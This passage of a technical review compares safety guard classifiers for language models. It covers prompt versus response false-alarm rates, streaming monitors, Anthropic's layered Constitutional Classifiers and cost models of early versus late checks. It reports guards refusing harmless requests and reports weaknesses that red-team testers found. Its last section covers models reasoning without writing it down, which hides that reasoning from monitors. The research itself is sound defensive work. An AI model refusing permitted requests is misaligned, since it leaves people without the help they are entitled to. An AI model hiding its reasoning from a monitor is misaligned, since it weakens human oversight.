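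### Accuracy on prompts and responses

Guards that can judge either the prompt or the response allow a direct comparison between acting early and acting late. The table gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding cases that each guard flagged in the Alibaba tests, averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench. WildGuard and PolyGuard are classifiers for finished text, and Qwen3Guard-Gen is the non-streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

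| Guard | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| WildGuard | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| PolyGuard | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| PGuard, one version | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| NExT-Guard | 17.4% | 44.1% |

Four of the six guards raised far fewer false alarms on responses than on prompts. A response can clear up an ambiguous question about poisons, for example by explaining how to store cleaning products safely. The two exceptions show that more text does not help every guard.

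On ordinary requests and conversations, the versions of PGuard flagged 3.7 to 5.1 percent of prompts and 2.3 to 2.8 percent of responses. The best version had an average F1 of 0.86 on unsafe responses, close to the 0.87 of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the finished text. The Streaming Content Monitor's F1 fell from 0.97 on its own kind of data to 0.59 on XSTest responses, so results on a developer's own benchmark can greatly overstate how well a monitor works on other data.

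SentGuard detected 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged an average of 7.4 percent of safe ones, ranging from 4.5 percent on WildGuardTest to 15.2 percent on Safe-RLHF. In a test of Kelp, replacing every flagged response with a refusal cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5 to 2.0 percent. Scores on a general helpfulness test fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10, but that test contains few requests that sound dangerous.

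#### A second look before stopping

A guard can check a response more closely after its first alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage to a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the first stage flags a token, the second predicts roughly how the response will continue, reasons about the response as a whole and gives its own verdict. The software stops the response only if both stages classify it as unsafe. The table shows results for GPT-4o's responses to attack prompts and to harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

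| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, prompt only | 55.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, prompt and full response | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| FreoStream, first stage only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream, both stages | 12.5% | 7.2% |

Each of these guards has 0.6 billion parameters. The second stage removed three quarters of the false refusals and raised the share of attacks let through by only half a percentage point. Most of the first stage's false alarms could therefore be avoided without waiting for the full response.

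Qwen3Guard-Stream looks much worse in these tests than in Alibaba's. Even the larger 8B version refused 11.4 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.5 percent in Alibaba's. The tests used different prompts and responses and counted refusals differently, so neither figure can be taken as the guard's general refusal rate for harmless requests.

FreoStream's second stage runs while the model keeps writing. The user may therefore read harmful sentences before the second stage finishes checking them, unless the service holds text back.

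### Layered checks in deployed systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such layers in a commercial service. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that reads the prompt and another that reads the response as it streams. The developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of harmful and permitted content. A later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that this first system refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs.

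The developers changed the newer system in three stages. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt, because some harmful text looks innocent by itself. This took about 50 percent more computation than the older design. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The rate halved, but the counts are small enough that the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, testers would find two or fewer weaknesses in 226,000 attempts about one time in five.

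Next, the developers put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size of the main one. It screens every exchange and passes on about 10 percent for a closer check. Being flagged at this stage doesn't lead directly to a refusal, so the first classifier can raise many false alarms. If a full check takes 1 unit of compute, screening takes about 0.33 per exchange and the second stage adds 0.10. Together with more efficient models and software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier.

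Finally, a probe on the protected model's activations took over the screening. During training, the developers averaged its scores over a window of consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not decide the result. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that mattered most for the verdict. This weighting lets the probe score an opening as harmless even if the response becomes harmful later. Anthropic's probe is designed to recognise harm once the text contains it, whereas StreamGuard is designed to predict it.

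The final system combines the probe with a separate classifier in the second stage. It uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. If the single classifier added about 35 percent to the compute needed to run the model, as the earlier figures suggest, the final system adds about 1 percent.

The final system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic in a trial in which it took no action. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The flag rate is hard to compare with the much higher rates of the general guards above, because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about, and because the rate includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones.

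A second check that reviews only the first one's alarms cannot catch what the first one misses. In the Alibaba tests, sending PGuard's alarms to a larger reasoning model raised the overall score on attack prompts from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by cancelling false alarms. On ordinary requests, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of responses, and the larger model confirmed about a quarter of those flags.

### What early and late checks cost

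Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 would lead to harmful responses. An early check on the prompt catches 80 percent of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, or 495 requests. A later check, made after part of the response has been written, catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent, or about 50 requests.

| | Early check | Late check |
|---|---|---|
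| Harmful responses stopped | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful responses missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless responses stopped | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 14% | 66% |

The early check stops about six harmless responses for each harmful one. A perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 would stop at most one harmless response for each harmful one, so most of these false alarms come from poor prediction.

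The table leaves out the text that users see before a late check stops a response, although the late check does better on every row. Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, a complete harmful response does 100, and the partial text shown before a harmful response is stopped late does e. The total harm is then 20 × 100 + 495 = 2,495 for the early check and 5 × 100 + 50 + 95e = 550 + 95e for the late one. The early check does less harm only if e is above about 20, meaning that the partial text does at least about a fifth as much harm as the complete response.

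The value of stopping early depends on the kind of harm. A threat or a graphic description can do most of its damage in the first sentence, so an early stop is worth more there than for a set of dangerous instructions, which may be useless if only half of it is written.

If the service holds the text back until the late check is complete, e is zero, but all 10,000 users wait. Under the same assumptions, holding the text back is better than the early check as long as one user's wait is less than about 0.19 times as bad as a false refusal. A delay of one sentence probably meets that condition for most uses, but a delay of several hundred tokens may not.

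The service can also use the early check only to decide whose text to hold back, and leave every refusal to the late check. Then only the 575 flagged users have to wait. If the two checks make independent errors, the early one flags 76 of the 95 harmful responses that the late one stops, so users see part of the other 19. The number of false refusals stays at about 50. Real errors are probably correlated, because both checks are less accurate on the same disguised requests. More harmful text would then be visible.

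An early false alarm does even less harm if it triggers a mild correction instead of a stop. Without its gate, REACT's edit to a single early activation raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by about 5.3 percentage points. At that rate, editing the 495 wrongly flagged requests would cause about 26 extra refusals, compared with 495 if they were all stopped. The edit prevented about three quarters of unsafe responses in the main REACT test, so it would prevent unsafe responses in about 60 of the 80 harmful cases flagged early.

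The late check would then screen the remaining 40 harmful responses. If it still caught 95 percent, 2 would get through, against 5 with the late check alone, and there would be about 76 false refusals in total. This estimate is optimistic because the edit would probably cause more refusals among requests that sound dangerous than among REACT's everyday test requests, and the harmful responses that remain after the edit may be harder to catch.

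### Reasoning that never reaches the text

A guard that reads only text cannot use reasoning that the model does not write down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names this as one of the main ways monitoring can fail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Harmful instructions still have to appear in the answer, where a guard can catch them. But the guard may get less warning from the written reasoning, which matters most when an AI agent's next action is irreversible.
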